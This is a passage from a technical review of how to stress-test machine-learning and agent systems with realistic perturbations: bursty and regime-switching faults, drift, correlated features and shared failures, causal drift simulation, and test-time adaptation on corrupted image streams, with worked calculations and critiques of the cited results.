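Existing agent tests differ on this point. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) injects faults at each tool step with a set probability between 0 and 0.5. The random seed changes with every recovery attempt, so each retry gets a fresh draw, which favours agents that retry at once. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), a retry clears a timeout half the time (r = 0.5) but never clears the other faults (r = 0). *ReliabilityBench* (2026) gives each fault type a probability and a yes-or-no entry for whether a retry can succeed, but that entry cannot represent a fault that clears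 if the agent waits.

### Several regimes, and changes that never reverse

In the two-state chain, a burst has the same chance of ending at every step, so burst lengths follow a geometric distribution. With a mean of 20 steps, 5 percent of bursts last a single step and 36 percent last more than 20. Many real outages instead have a typical length, such as the time a server takes to restart. *Layered Constructions for Low-Delay Streaming Codes* (2013) also uses the Fritchman model, a chain with more states that produces other distributions of burst length. Engineers commonly use such chains to model fading signals on mobile links.

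A general regime model has a table of probabilities Pᵢⱼ of moving from regime i to regime j, and a separate distribution of perturbations for each regime. Suppose that at each step a service moves from normal to degraded with probability 0.01, from degraded back to normal with probability 0.08 or to an outage with probability 0.02, and from an outage to normal with probability 0.1. In the long run, the flows into and out of each regime balance, so the service is normal 89 percent of the time, degraded 9 percent and in an outage 2 percent. The model is stationary if every regime can eventually lead to every other and the tester draws the first regime from these long-run shares.

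If r = 0, the system never leaves the bad state, as with a stuck memory cell. A process that starts in the good state is then not stationary, because the probability that it has entered the bad state within n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which grows towards 1. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, calculate how much independent bit flips in a neural network's stored weights change its output. They call independence a first-order abstraction, because stuck cells and burst errors would add covariance terms to their formulas, and they leave such faults for later work.

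Duffey (2026), in *Admissibility Alignment*, tests decision rules under a permanent regime change. Each simulated run starts in a normal regime and has a 2 percent chance per step of entering an adverse one, where it stays. Over 20 steps, the chance of a change is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33 percent. An aggressive rule earns 1.2 per normal step and a conservative rule earns 1.0. Both lose 2 per adverse step, and the aggressive rule loses another 10 when the regime changes. In 200,000 runs per rule, the average totals were close, at 8.75 for the aggressive rule and 8.87 for the conservative one. But the total fell to −40 or lower, which Duffey counts as a violation, in 7.8 percent of aggressive runs and 2.0 percent of conservative ones.

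These percentages follow from the chain. The conservative rule reaches −40 only if the regime changes at the first step, which has a probability of 2 percent. The aggressive rule reaches it if the regime changes within the first four steps, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98⁴, or 7.8 percent.

Duffey did not run a version with independent adverse steps, but its results are easy to calculate. On average, 3.7 of the 20 steps are adverse. If steps were adverse independently at the same average rate, fewer than one run in a billion would violate the limit under either rule. The aggressive rule's average would also fall to about 2.3, because 98 percent of runs would contain an adverse step and incur the one-time loss. A test with independent steps would therefore show a large difference in averages and none in violations, the reverse of Duffey's result. The size of either difference depends on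 payoffs that Duffey chose for illustration.

### Steps, ramps, walks, cycles and jumps

Other generators change the level of a perturbation directly. In the formulas below, dₜ is again the perturbation at step t, eₜ is a fresh normal draw, and the other letters are parameters.

| Generator | Formula | What it can represent | Stationary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step change | dₜ = m before step T, m + j from T on | An update that alters a data field | No |
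| Ramp | dₜ = m + vt | A lens coating that wears | No |
| Random walk | dₜ = dₜ₋₁ + s eₜ | A sensor whose zero point wanders | No: the variance grows by s² per step |
| Recurring cycle | dₜ = A sin(2πt/T + φ) | Daily changes in light or traffic | Only if each run gets a random phase φ |
| Heavy-tailed jumps | dₜ = s uₜ, with uₜ from Student's t distribution | Rare, extreme sensor spikes | Yes, if the draws are independent |

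A one-way regime change is a step change at a random time. A ramp can end at the same level as a step, but each change along the ramp may be too small for a monitor to detect. Ramps and random walks need a limit because a real sensor cannot drift forever. A random walk reflected at fixed limits eventually settles into a stationary distribution.

When a perturbation is cyclic, a run much shorter than its period T shows only a ramp. If these short runs all start at the same phase, the test always covers the same part of the cycle.

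Extreme draws from a t distribution become more common as its degrees of freedom, ν, decrease. With ν = 3 and the scale set to give a standard deviation of 1, about one draw in 300 lies more than five standard deviations from zero, compared with about one in 1.7 million for normal noise. Two tests with equal variance can therefore contain very different extremes. If the jumps accumulate, the process becomes a nonstationary random walk with heavy-tailed steps.

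*Stability of In-Context Learning* (Wang and Xia, 2026) applies versions of three of these ideas. Wang and Xia propose a formula for how many worked examples a language model needs in its prompt to pick up a task, which is called in-context learning. The formula assumes independent examples without extreme values. To see what happens when that assumption fails, they replaced the language model with ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, and the examples with random vectors. They then looked for the number of examples beyond which accuracy levelled off.

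| Change to the examples | None | Mild | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Drift": shift of 0, 0.01, 0.05, 0.10 | 30 | 35 | 48 | 70 |
| Heavy tails: normal, then ν = 10, 5, 3 | 62 | 70 | 92 | 120 |
| AR(1) dependence: a = 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 30 | 38 | 50 | 70 |

The dependence test changes only the correlation between examples, so correlation alone accounts for the rise from 30 to 70 examples. Each extra correlated example adds less information. The heavy-tail test keeps the variance fixed and changes only the shape of the distribution. But the drift test adds the same shift to every example, so the process remains stationary and the test gives no evidence about gradual drift. None of the three tests involves a language model.

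### Fitting a generator to a log

To fit the two-state chain, a tester codes each call in a log as 0 for success or 1 for a fault. *Reliability and Error Burst Length Analysis of Wireless Multi-Connectivity* (2019) does this with recordings from a wireless testbed, where a missing sequence number marks a lost packet. Counting transitions gives both parameters:

p ≈ (moves from 0 to 1) / (all moves from 0)

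r ≈ (moves from 1 to 0) / (all moves from 1)

If the model fits, the run lengths should follow a roughly geometric distribution with a mean close to 1/r. The autocorrelation, which is the correlation between the log and a copy of itself shifted by h steps, should fall as aʰ. If it falls quickly at first and then levels off, the log probably contains further regimes or drift.

Change-point detection looks for lasting shifts. The simplest method tries every split of the log, computes the mean on each side and keeps the split with the smallest total squared error. It accepts the split only if the error falls by more than a set penalty, and then repeats the search within each part. Wang and Xia use a similar method to find where their accuracy curves level off, fitting a straight line on each side of the split. Correlated data easily cause false detections, because a long burst looks like a lasting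 change until it ends. With a penalty designed for independent data, the method will detect too many changes.

Counting transitions also doesn't work if only some calls fail in the bad state, since a success no longer proves that the state is good. The tester then needs a hidden Markov model, which estimates the unseen states and the parameters together. Bursts can also look shorter than they were, because logs record only the calls that someone made. If an agent gives up after two failures, the log doesn't show how much longer the fault lasted.

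A generator can match single steps and still fail to reproduce whole runs. Bouazizi fitted Markov chains to the network traffic of AI services and compared their output with held-out traffic, using the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions (0 means identical, 1 means no overlap). The gap was about 0.13 for packet size and 0.14 for the time between packets, but 0.48 for the total bytes in a connection, where a generator without memory did almost as well (0.51). One reason is that size, timing and direction each had a separate chain, so the model lost the relationships between them.

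Even a long log may contain little data on rare regimes. In the retry example, 1,000 calls contain about 100 faults but only five bursts. The variance-inflation factor is 35, so the standard error of the fault rate is 5.6 percentage points, compared with 0.9 if the faults were independent. With only five bursts, the estimated mean burst length of 20 has a standard error of about 9. The tester would need about 95 bursts, or 19,000 calls, to reduce that error to 2.

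A permanent change is even harder to estimate from data because it can happen only once in each deployment, so testers have to pool many deployments or rely on judgement. Iannillo and colleagues based the mix of faults in their test on public failure reports, which don't measure how often faults occur in operation. They set by hand the chance that an intermittent fault ends, at 0.3 per call.

### Shuffling a recorded sequence

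A tester who has a recorded sequence of perturbations can create a matched control without fitting a model. The tester replays the perturbations in their original order and then in random order. The shuffled replay is the control that the gust experiment lacked. Averaging over many shuffles prevents one unusual order from determining the result.

The shuffle must cover the whole record. In the retry example, a typical burst is longer than a task. If the tester shuffled calls only within each task, the 86 percent of tasks without faults would still have none, and bursts would appear to make no difference. Shuffling all the calls before dividing them into tasks gives the correct control, with 35 percent success.

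Shuffling blocks of consecutive steps, while keeping the order inside each block, shows which time scale matters. If blocks of 50 steps reproduce the original result but blocks of 5 do not, the effect comes from dependence over more than 5 steps.

A full shuffle also removes drift and any link between faults and circumstances. Suppose a tool fails mostly at busy hours, when requests are also harder. The tester can shift the fault sequence along the record by a random amount and wrap the end round to the beginning. This keeps the bursts but breaks their link with the requests. Comparing results from the shift and the full shuffle helps separate the effect of persistence from the effect of timing.

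Replaying a recording also checks a generator fitted to it. If a system does worse on the recording than on the generator's output, the generator has left out something that matters to that system. *DFTS2* (2021), which simulates sending a neural network's intermediate results over an unreliable network, allows this comparison because it accepts independent, Gilbert–Elliott and recorded losses.

### Going beyond the record

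A fitted generator reproduces only the kinds of disturbance in its log, but a stress test should cover conditions that have not occurred yet. Testers can do this by pushing the parameters past their fitted values. *Adding Forward Erasure Correction to QUIC* (2018), which describes adding redundant packets to a network protocol so that a receiver can rebuild lost ones, argues for this kind of test. Earlier studies had used uniform losses or short bursts, in one case with an average length of 2, and the paper recommends longer bursts.

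The tester has to decide what stays fixed when a parameter changes. In the retry example, suppose the mean burst length rises from 20 to 60. If the fault rate stays at 10 percent, success without retries rises from 86 to 89 percent, because the same number of faults falls on fewer tasks. If p stays the same, the fault rate rises to 25 percent and success falls to 71 percent.

Changing different parameters can also affect results very differently. Duffey claims that modest increases in the frequency or severity of the adverse regime can disproportionately raise the risk of extreme losses while barely changing the average. Arithmetic on his example supports this only for severity. If the loss per adverse step rises from 2 to 2.2, the conservative rule's violation rate rises from 2 to 4 percent and its average falls by 8 percent. If the chance of the adverse regime rises from 2 to 3 percent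 per step, the violation rate rises only to 3 percent, but the average falls by half.

Pushing a generator's parameters doesn't show how likely the new conditions are, so Duffey treats all results as conditional on the stated generator. It also doesn't replace trying a different generator. Bouazizi analysed tests in which two models answered 125 questions about video clips while the network dropped packets independently. Up to 10 percent loss, neither model's score changed by more than three answers, and at 30 percent both were close to guessing. The tests covered a wide range of loss rates, but Bouazizi points out that tolerance to correlated loss remains unmeasured.

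## Perturbations that depend on context or strike several features at once

Persistence leaves the average accuracy of a model without memory unchanged, but context dependence does not. Write q(x) for the probability that a perturbation hits case x, and h(x) for its harm, meaning how much it raises the model's chance of error on that case. Then

average error = clean error + mean(q) × mean(h) + Cov(q, h)

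The covariance Cov(q, h) is positive if perturbations mainly affect the cases where they do the most harm. Independent noise affects every case with the same probability, so the covariance is zero.

As a calculated example, suppose 20 percent of cases are hard. The model's error rate on them is 20 percent when they are clean and 60 percent when they are perturbed. On easy cases the rates are 2 and 10 percent. The perturbation always hits 10 percent of all cases:

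| Cases that the perturbation hits | Average error (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6 |
| A random tenth of all cases | 7.0 |
| Only hard cases | 9.6 |
| Only easy cases | 6.4 |

Perturbing only the hard cases adds 4.0 points of error, compared with 1.4 points for a random tenth of cases, because the perturbation raises the error rate more on hard cases than on easy ones. If the model already got 90 percent of hard cases wrong and the perturbation raised that to 95 percent, the increase would be smaller than on easy cases, and perturbing only the hard cases would add less total error than perturbing a random tenth.

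Weather can create this kind of dependence. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation* that a car's camera may capture poor images in heavy rain or dense fog. Glare, which featured in NHTSA's crash summary, depends on the time of day and the direction of travel. The context can also be the system's own behaviour, as in the robot-tracking test, where target loss occurred only while the robot had the person near the centre of the image.

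*CoPEM* (2022) describes a way to model such errors for self-driving cars. The error model takes the true position of every object from a simulator, then removes some objects and shifts others before passing the result to the car. Detection rates and error sizes vary with conditions and the object's position, so a distant object can have a lower detection rate and larger errors than one directly ahead.

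To distinguish between the last three rows of the table, the tester has to record the circumstances of each fault as well as the overall fault rate. The tester can then reassign the recorded perturbations to random cases as a matched control. The difference between the error rates under the original and random assignments estimates the covariance term.

### Several features moving together

Features that shift together add up in much the same way as successive pushes on a robot. Suppose a linear model computes a score by multiplying each feature by a weight and adding the results. Write w for the list of weights and Σ for the covariance matrix of the perturbations, which contains each feature's variance and the covariance of each pair. The variance that the perturbations add to the score is w′Σw. If every perturbation has variance 1 and every pair has correlation ρ, this becomes

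w′Σw = (1 − ρ) × (sum of squared weights) + ρ × (sum of weights)²

With ten features and a correlation of 0.6, the result depends on the signs of the weights:

| Weights | Variance, independent | Variance, correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| All +1 | 10 | 64 |
| Alternating +1 and −1 | 10 | 4 |

Correlated perturbations mostly raise or lower all features together. Equal weights add up these shared changes, while weights that alternate in sign cancel them. If the noise is normally distributed and a case's score is 5 units above the decision threshold, independent noise pushes the score below the threshold 5.7 percent of the time. Correlated noise does so 27 percent of the time with equal weights and 0.6 percent of the time with alternating ones.

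For a nonlinear model and small perturbations, the gradient of the score replaces w. Because the gradient differs from case to case, the same correlation can hurt some predictions and protect others.

Correlation alone can also change what a neural network learns from noise. Preble, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness*, added noise to one layer of a small network that classifies images of clothing, and retrained the later layers. One version of the noise copied the covariance of the changes that motion blur causes in that layer. Another had the same variance in each unit but no correlation between units. On strongly blurred images, accuracy was 64 percent with the correlated noise, 29 percent with the uncorrelated noise and 30 percent with none. The benefit largely disappeared when the covariance came from a different natural image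 change. The noise was used in training as a defence, so these results don't show which kind does more harm in a test.

Drift gives a more direct comparison. In *Feature-Context Consistency*, Bayram and Cordy (2026) built a detector for fraudulent accounts in a network. It scores how well an account's features fit the average features of its neighbours, with a threshold that flags 5 percent of legitimate accounts. They then let the features drift for 20 steps without retraining the detector. At each step they added a random increment to every account's features and recomputed the neighbours' averages. The increments had the same variance in every version of the test. The table shows the percentage of legitimate accounts the detector flagged at the end.

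| Increments to the features | XBlock (Ethereum wallets) | Reddit (users) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, independent | 8.4 | 9.0 |
| Normal, correlation 0.3 | 12.8 | 2.8 |
| Normal, correlation 0.6 | 15.4 | 0.2 |
| Heavy-tailed, ν = 10 | 10.8 | 9.0 |
| Heavy-tailed, ν = 3 | 7.6 | 6.6 |

Correlation nearly doubled the false alarms on XBlock and almost eliminated them on Reddit. Increments with the heaviest tails gave slightly fewer false alarms than normal increments, because at equal variance most accounts move less and a few move much more. The comparison has no error bars, but all the rates are multiples of 0.2 percent, which suggests a sample of 500 accounts. If so, the rise on XBlock from 8.4 to 15.4 percent is more than three standard errors, but the small drops under heavy tails could be chance. The choice of detector mattered more than the type of drift, since a version without neighbour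 information flagged 55 to 97 percent of legitimate accounts.

Bayram and Cordy attribute the opposite effects to the direction of the drift. The score hardly changes when an account and its neighbours move in the direction in which they agreed during training. In this explanation, correlated drift follows that direction on Reddit, where accounts closely resemble their neighbours (average similarity 0.68), but not on XBlock (0.30).

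This fits the linear example, but the evidence is indirect. The figure of 0.68 measures the similarity between an account and its neighbours, while the correlation of 0.6 in the drift is between different features of one account, so their closeness doesn't show that the directions match. A better check would be to shift all features by the same amount and measure the change in score on each dataset.

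Further tests weakened the link between accounts and their neighbours. When each account also had its own drift, as large as the shared one, false alarms rose from 7.5 to 13.2 percent on Reddit but only from 5.4 to 6.2 percent on XBlock. Adding 30 percent more network connections on top of the feature drift did more damage, raising false alarms to about 25 percent on both datasets.

### Records that cannot exist

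As with the breast-cancer measurements, independent noise on a personnel file can create impossible records, such as a 20-year-old with 30 years of service. Matching the covariance makes pairs of features vary together on average, but it doesn't rule out impossible individual records.

Shuffling works as a control for the order of faults, but shuffling one column of a table has the same weakness. It gives each person someone else's value, even though the column's marginal distribution stays the same.

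Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, instead simulate the process that generates the records and change a single link in it. They used a survey on mental health among technology workers. Two classifiers made of many decision trees, XGBoost and a random forest, predict from 22 features whether a respondent has sought treatment. The simulation works as follows:

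1. The PC algorithm estimates a causal graph from the survey. It links two variables only if they stay statistically dependent whichever other variables it holds fixed. The researchers added some constraints, such as that nothing in the survey causes age or gender and that treatment causes none of the other variables.
2. For each variable with causes in the graph, they fit a regression on those causes plus random noise. Variables without causes get values from distributions fitted to the data.
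3. They check that the simulated records match the survey in their covariances and in the distribution of each feature, and that the classifiers do about equally well on both.
4. They weaken the link from "work interference", meaning how far a respondent's condition interferes with work, to treatment. Over 20 equal steps, its coefficients shrink to half their original size. At each step they generate new records and test the unchanged classifiers.

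In this scenario, workers become less likely to seek professional help, even though their condition interferes with their work as much as before. Treatment affects no other variable in the graph, so changing its equation cannot change any input and produces pure concept drift.

Over the 20 steps, XGBoost's accuracy fell from 78.9 to 70.2 percent, and its precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) fell from 78.3 to 68.8 percent. The researchers describe its recall (the share of treated respondents that it finds) as stable, but it fell from 83.3 to 73.3 percent in their step-by-step figures. The random forest had a similar breaking point.

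Lafrance and colleagues define the breaking point as the smallest weakening that takes the model's precision below their minimum of 70 percent. XGBoost's breaking point was about 35 percent. In 50 repetitions with new random records, the 95 percent interval ran from 21 to 44 percent, so they treat the figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate. They also weakened, one at a time, the links of the five features that most influenced the model's predictions. Only work interference had a breaking point within the tested range. Its influence was six times that of the next feature, so a tester could have suspected it without the simulation.

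### Why the input monitors missed it

Input monitors look for differences between recent inputs and a reference sample, but in this simulation the inputs had not changed. Neither of two standard tests detected a change in work interference at any step, and a third method, which checks whether the features still fit their usual joint pattern, never raised an alarm. A monitor of how often the model predicts treatment would also have missed the drift, because the model's predictions depend only on its inputs.

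One monitor did raise alarms, at 14 of the 21 measurements. It tracked whichever of the 22 features differed most from the reference sample, and Lafrance and colleagues attribute its alarms to sampling noise. No input drifted, so these alarms were false, which shows that the monitor's limit was too low for samples of 500 records.

Comparing predictions with true outcomes reveals the drift, but only once the outcomes arrive. The simulated drift takes about five weeks, assuming 300 cases a day. An alarm set to go off when precision has fallen by 5 points would go off at step 6 if outcomes were known immediately and at step 10 if they arrived a week late. If they arrived a month late, it would not go off before the simulation ended.

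### How much depends on the graph

The PC algorithm recovered the correct graph for a synthetic dataset called LUCAS, but the true graph for the survey is unknown. Lafrance and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with three other graphs. They made two by loosening the statistical threshold and dropping constraints, and the third by adding a deliberately implausible arrow from treatment to an employer's mental-health benefits. The breaking points were about 35, 30 and 40 percent, all within the interval for the original graph.

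This agreement shows that the other links in the graph matter little to the result. It doesn't test whether work interference really causes people to seek treatment, because the scenario weakens that link in every graph. The survey answers were all collected at once, so they cannot establish which came first. The method also assumes that no hidden factor affects both, though the severity of the condition could. In the graph with the implausible arrow, treatment affects an input, so the inputs are no longer guaranteed to stay the same. The method also doesn't estimate how likely a 35 percent weakening is.

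For comparison, the researchers shuffled the work interference values among a growing share of records. With all values shuffled, precision fell to 54.5 percent, well below the 68.8 percent at the end of the causal drift. According to them, precision fell further because shuffling destroys the relationships between features. But full shuffling also removes all of the feature's connection with treatment, while the drift only halved a coefficient. With half the values shuffled, precision was 70.1 percent, close to the result at the end of the drift. The comparison therefore does not establish how much impossible records distort a robustness test.

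### Faults shared between components

Dependence between components matters most when a system relies on backups. If two sensors each fail with probability p and their failures have correlation ρ, then

P(both fail) = p² + ρ p(1 − p)

Two independent sensors that each fail 1 percent of the time fail together 0.01 percent of the time. If their failures instead have a correlation of 0.1, they fail together 0.11 percent of the time, about eleven times as often. One cause that disables both sensors 0.1 percent of the time can produce this correlation, even if their other faults are independent. A third sensor exposed to the same cause would hardly help, because all three would still fail together about 0.1 percent of the time, compared with 0.0001 percent if they were independent.

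The shared cause can be the context. Suppose fog is present 5 percent of the time, and each of two sensors fails 10.5 percent of the time in fog and 0.5 percent otherwise. Each sensor then fails 1 percent of the time overall. Even if the failures are independent once the weather is known, both sensors fail together 0.058 percent of the time, almost six times the 0.01 percent expected in a test that draws each sensor's faults separately at 1 percent.

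Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that their failures are independent under the same conditions. They extend this warning to multi-agent AI systems, citing experiments in which agents that shared a model often failed together. A second agent that uses the same model may therefore be a poor check on the first.

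A fault in one component can also cause a fault in another. In a self-driving car, cameras and laser scanners pass data to modules that detect objects, and these pass their results to a module that locates the objects on the road. Pan, Zhang and colleagues call an error primary if it arises in the module itself and propagated if it comes from faulty input. For example, a detector makes a primary error if it misses a car in a clear image, and a propagated error if it misses the car because the camera's image is too noisy.

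Their driving simulator can inject errors into a chosen module at a chosen time and probability. It alters the messages between modules, for example by adding Gaussian noise to an image or deleting some of the laser scanner's points. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) describes an earlier dataset from such a simulator, in which one detector for camera images and one for laser data run side by side and feed the location module.

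The model for that dataset gives each module m an error rate that depends on recent errors elsewhere:

λₘ(t) = own rate of m + sum of the rates triggered by earlier errors in other modules

Suppose the location module makes 2 primary errors an hour. The detectors make 10 errors an hour, and each of those errors triggers 0.3 location errors on average. The location module then makes 5 errors an hour, although a test with clean inputs would find only 2. If the detectors' errors double, its total rises to 8 without any change in the module. Pan, Hong and Xie report that models with a separate, independent error process for each module fitted the simulator data less well.

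Errors that one module triggers in another can be hard to distinguish from errors with a shared cause, because error logs do not record which errors were triggered by others, and an upstream error only makes a downstream error more likely. If two modules often fail within a second of each other, one may have triggered the other, or fog may have affected both. Injecting errors into one module while the weather stays fixed can separate these explanations, because only triggering would then raise the other module's error rate.

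When a tester injects errors independently into every module, the errors can still propagate between modules, so the final errors can be correlated. To reproduce a shared cause such as fog, the tester has to make several injections depend on the same simulated condition. The simulator can't show how often either kind of fault occurs on real roads, because the tester chooses the injection times and probabilities.

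## Corrupted image streams and models that adapt while running

Test-time adaptation aims for higher accuracy on unfamiliar images, but it can make the model's answer for one image depend on the images that came with it or before it. The order of the images can therefore change the model's average accuracy, which cannot happen with a fixed classifier.

### How a model adapts without labels

Most methods work on the network's batch-normalisation layers. These layers rescale the values in each channel, which is the output of one learned filter across the image:

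output = γ (f − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

Here f is a value in the channel, μ and σ² are the channel's mean and variance, ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and γ and β are learned parameters. An ordinary model takes μ and σ² from its training data. Fog or noise shifts the values, so the training statistics no longer fit. The simplest adaptation replaces them with the mean and variance of the incoming batch, usually 64 images.

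Tent, a method from 2021, adds a second step. It computes the entropy of each prediction, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the probability the model assigns to class i. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when all classes are equally likely. Tent changes γ and β slightly in the direction that lowers the entropy, then uses the new values for the next batch.

Both steps help when every batch is a random sample. *NOTE* (Gong, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) tested them on CIFAR10-C, which applies ImageNet-C's 15 types of corruption to small images in ten classes. At the highest severity, the unadapted network misclassified 42.3 percent of images. New batch statistics reduced this to 21.6 percent, and Tent to 18.8 percent.

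### What goes wrong when one class dominates

Suppose a channel has the value 1 for trucks and −1 for birds, and fog adds 3 to both. A batch with equal numbers of each has a mean of 3, and the layer restores the values 1 and −1 by subtracting it. A batch of trucks alone has a mean of 4, so subtraction gives 0, halfway between the values for trucks and birds, which removes the information that identified the class along with the fog.

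The entropy step has a different weakness. Write zᵢ for the model's score for class i before it converts scores into probabilities, and z̄ for the average score weighted by those probabilities. From the derivation that Ma, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, give, it follows that minimising entropy pushes zᵢ by an amount proportional to

pᵢ (zᵢ − z̄)

The push raises any class score that is already above average, whether or not that class is correct. Because all images share γ and β, an update from a batch of trucks can make the model more likely to classify the next bird as a truck. That wrong prediction then contributes to the next update.

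To measure the effect of long runs of one class, Gong and colleagues reordered the images without altering them. For CIFAR10-C and CIFAR100-C, they used a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to 1. *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) explains that the tester divides the stream into time slots and draws the share of each class's images that goes into each slot. A lower concentration parameter makes the shares more uneven and the runs longer. Gong and colleagues set it to 0.1. For ImageNet-C, they sorted the images by class.

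The table shows the percentage of images misclassified by ResNet18, averaged over three runs.

| | CIFAR10-C, random order | CIFAR10-C, runs | CIFAR100-C, random order | CIFAR100-C, runs | ImageNet-C, random order | ImageNet-C, runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 42.3 | 42.3 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 86.1 | 86.1 |
| New statistics for each batch | 21.6 | 73.4 | 46.6 | 65.0 | 76.0 | 96.9 |
| Moving average of statistics | 21.7 | 63.6 | 46.5 | 49.6 | 75.9 | 89.0 |
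| Tent | 18.8 | 76.4 | 40.3 | 66.9 | 76.0 | 96.9 |
| LAME | 44.1 | 36.2 | 68.8 | 63.3 | 86.3 | 82.7 |
| NOTE | 20.1 | 21.1 | 46.4 | 47.0 | 70.3 | 80.6 |

Image order made no difference to the unadapted network, as expected. But when images arrived in runs of one class, Tent's error on CIFAR10-C was four times as high as in random order. Most of the harm came from normalizing with each batch's own statistics, which alone raised the error to 73.4 percent. This step carries nothing from one batch to the next, so order affects it only by determining which images share a batch. Larger batches reduced the damage for most methods.

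LAME leaves the network unchanged and adjusts its output probabilities so that similar images in a batch get similar predictions. This helped when neighbouring images usually had the same label and hurt slightly when they did not. Methods can therefore rank in the opposite order on random and correlated streams.

### The same setting can mean different correlation

A concentration of 0.1 produces much weaker correlation when there are many classes. *GoTTA be Diverse* (2026) uses a version of the test that draws the class proportions of each batch directly. With K classes and concentration δ, the probability that two images in a batch have the same class is

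(δ + 1) / (Kδ + 1)

For δ = 0.1, this is 55 percent with 10 classes, 10 percent with 100 classes and 1.1 percent with 1,000 classes, so a batch drawn from 1,000 classes is still diverse. Sorting the images by class reduces diversity much more. ImageNet-C has 50 images per class for each corruption, so a sorted batch of 64 contains only two or three classes.

This probably explains why *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) later found almost no effect. It also used a concentration of 0.1, but on ImageNet-C's 1,000 classes, and no method's accuracy changed by more than 0.7 points compared with random order. Testers should report how many classes a typical batch contains, because the concentration alone does not determine it.

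### Two remedies in NOTE

NOTE's first remedy, instance-aware normalisation, does not rely on other images in the batch. For each image and channel, the layer compares the image's own mean with the stored mean. If the gap is at most four standard errors, the layer uses the stored mean. Otherwise, it moves the stored mean towards the image's mean by the excess. It treats the variance the same way.

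The other remedy, prediction-balanced reservoir sampling, keeps a memory of 64 earlier images for the updates. It works as follows:

1. While there is room, the memory stores every image with its predicted class.
2. Once the memory is full, an image from a less common class replaces a random image from the most common class in the memory.
3. An image from the most common class replaces another of the same class with probability m/n, where m is the number of that class in memory and n the number seen so far. This keeps old and new images equally likely to remain.
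4. After every 64 images, the model updates its stored statistics, γ and β using the memory instead of the latest batch.

On the correlated CIFAR10-C stream, the new normalisation alone gave an error of 24.6 percent, the memory alone 27.5 percent and both together 21.1 percent. Balancing the classes was not essential there, since an ordinary random memory with the new normalisation gave 20.5 percent. On CIFAR100-C, balancing reduced the error slightly, from 48.2 to 47.0 percent.

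Gong and colleagues installed the new normalisation layers before training, so part of the gain over the unadapted network may come from the different training rather than the adaptation. A user with an already trained model may not get the same benefit.

### Three ways to change the corruption

In NOTE's synthetic streams, the labels arrive in runs while the corruption stays at one severity. Other tests keep the labels in random order and change the corruption. *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) treats changes in the underlying distribution and correlation between neighbouring inputs as separate dimensions.

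The simplest design, Concatenated ImageNet-C (CIN-C), joins the 15 ImageNet-C corruption types end to end at the highest severity. It contains 50,000 images of each type, 750,000 in total. The corruption type changes abruptly, and the model keeps its updates from one type to the next.

Carrying a model's updates over from one corruption to the next can help or harm accuracy, depending on the network. Ma and colleagues tested Tent with a fresh start for each corruption and then on one continuous stream. With ResNet-50, accuracy averaged 40.0 percent with fresh starts and 31.2 percent on the continuous stream, slightly below the 31.5 percent their baseline reached without updates. With ViT-B/16, a vision transformer that has no batch normalisation, the continuous stream raised accuracy from 53.1 to 58.6 percent.

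In a severity ramp, each corruption rises gradually from level 1 to level 5 and falls back to level 1 before the next begins, so the type changes only when the corruption is mild. If every level lasts equally long, the average severity is 2.8. Comparing this ramp with a joined stream at level 5 therefore mixes the effect of gradual change with that of milder corruption. A matched control would contain the same images and levels in shuffled order.

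Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, introduced Continuously Changing Corruptions, or CCC, which controls the difficulty. They built it in four steps:

1. They divided severity into steps of 0.25, from 0 to 5, and applied two corruptions to each image.
2. They measured an unadapted ResNet-50's accuracy on 5,000 images for every combination of types and severities, more than 463 million corrupted images in all.
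3. They set a target accuracy for the unadapted model: 34 percent for CCC-Easy, 17 percent for CCC-Medium or 2 percent for CCC-Hard.
4. They moved from one corruption to the next by either lowering the first or raising the second by 0.25, choosing whichever kept accuracy closer to the target. Each step lasts for 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 images.

With three difficulties, three speeds and three orders of corruption, there are 27 streams, each with 7.5 million images.

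### Why joined streams looked safer than they were

Press and colleagues give three reasons why CIN-C is misleading. It is too short to show whether a slow decline will continue. Its difficulty varies widely, which makes it hard to distinguish a failing model from a difficult corruption. Unadapted ResNet-50 classifies 59 percent of images correctly with the brightness corruption but less than 3 percent with impulse noise. Finally, all its changes are abrupt, whereas real changes such as nightfall or dust buildup are gradual.

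They define a method as collapsed if its accuracy falls below that of the unadapted model. The table shows ResNet-50's accuracy in percent.

| | CIN-C | CCC-Easy | CCC-Medium | CCC-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| New statistics for each batch | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
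| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA, a version of Tent that filters out uncertain and repetitive predictions, looks like one of the best methods on CIN-C but almost completely fails on CCC-Medium, which is about as difficult. CoTTA also collapsed at all three difficulties, even though it restores a small random share of its original weights at every step.

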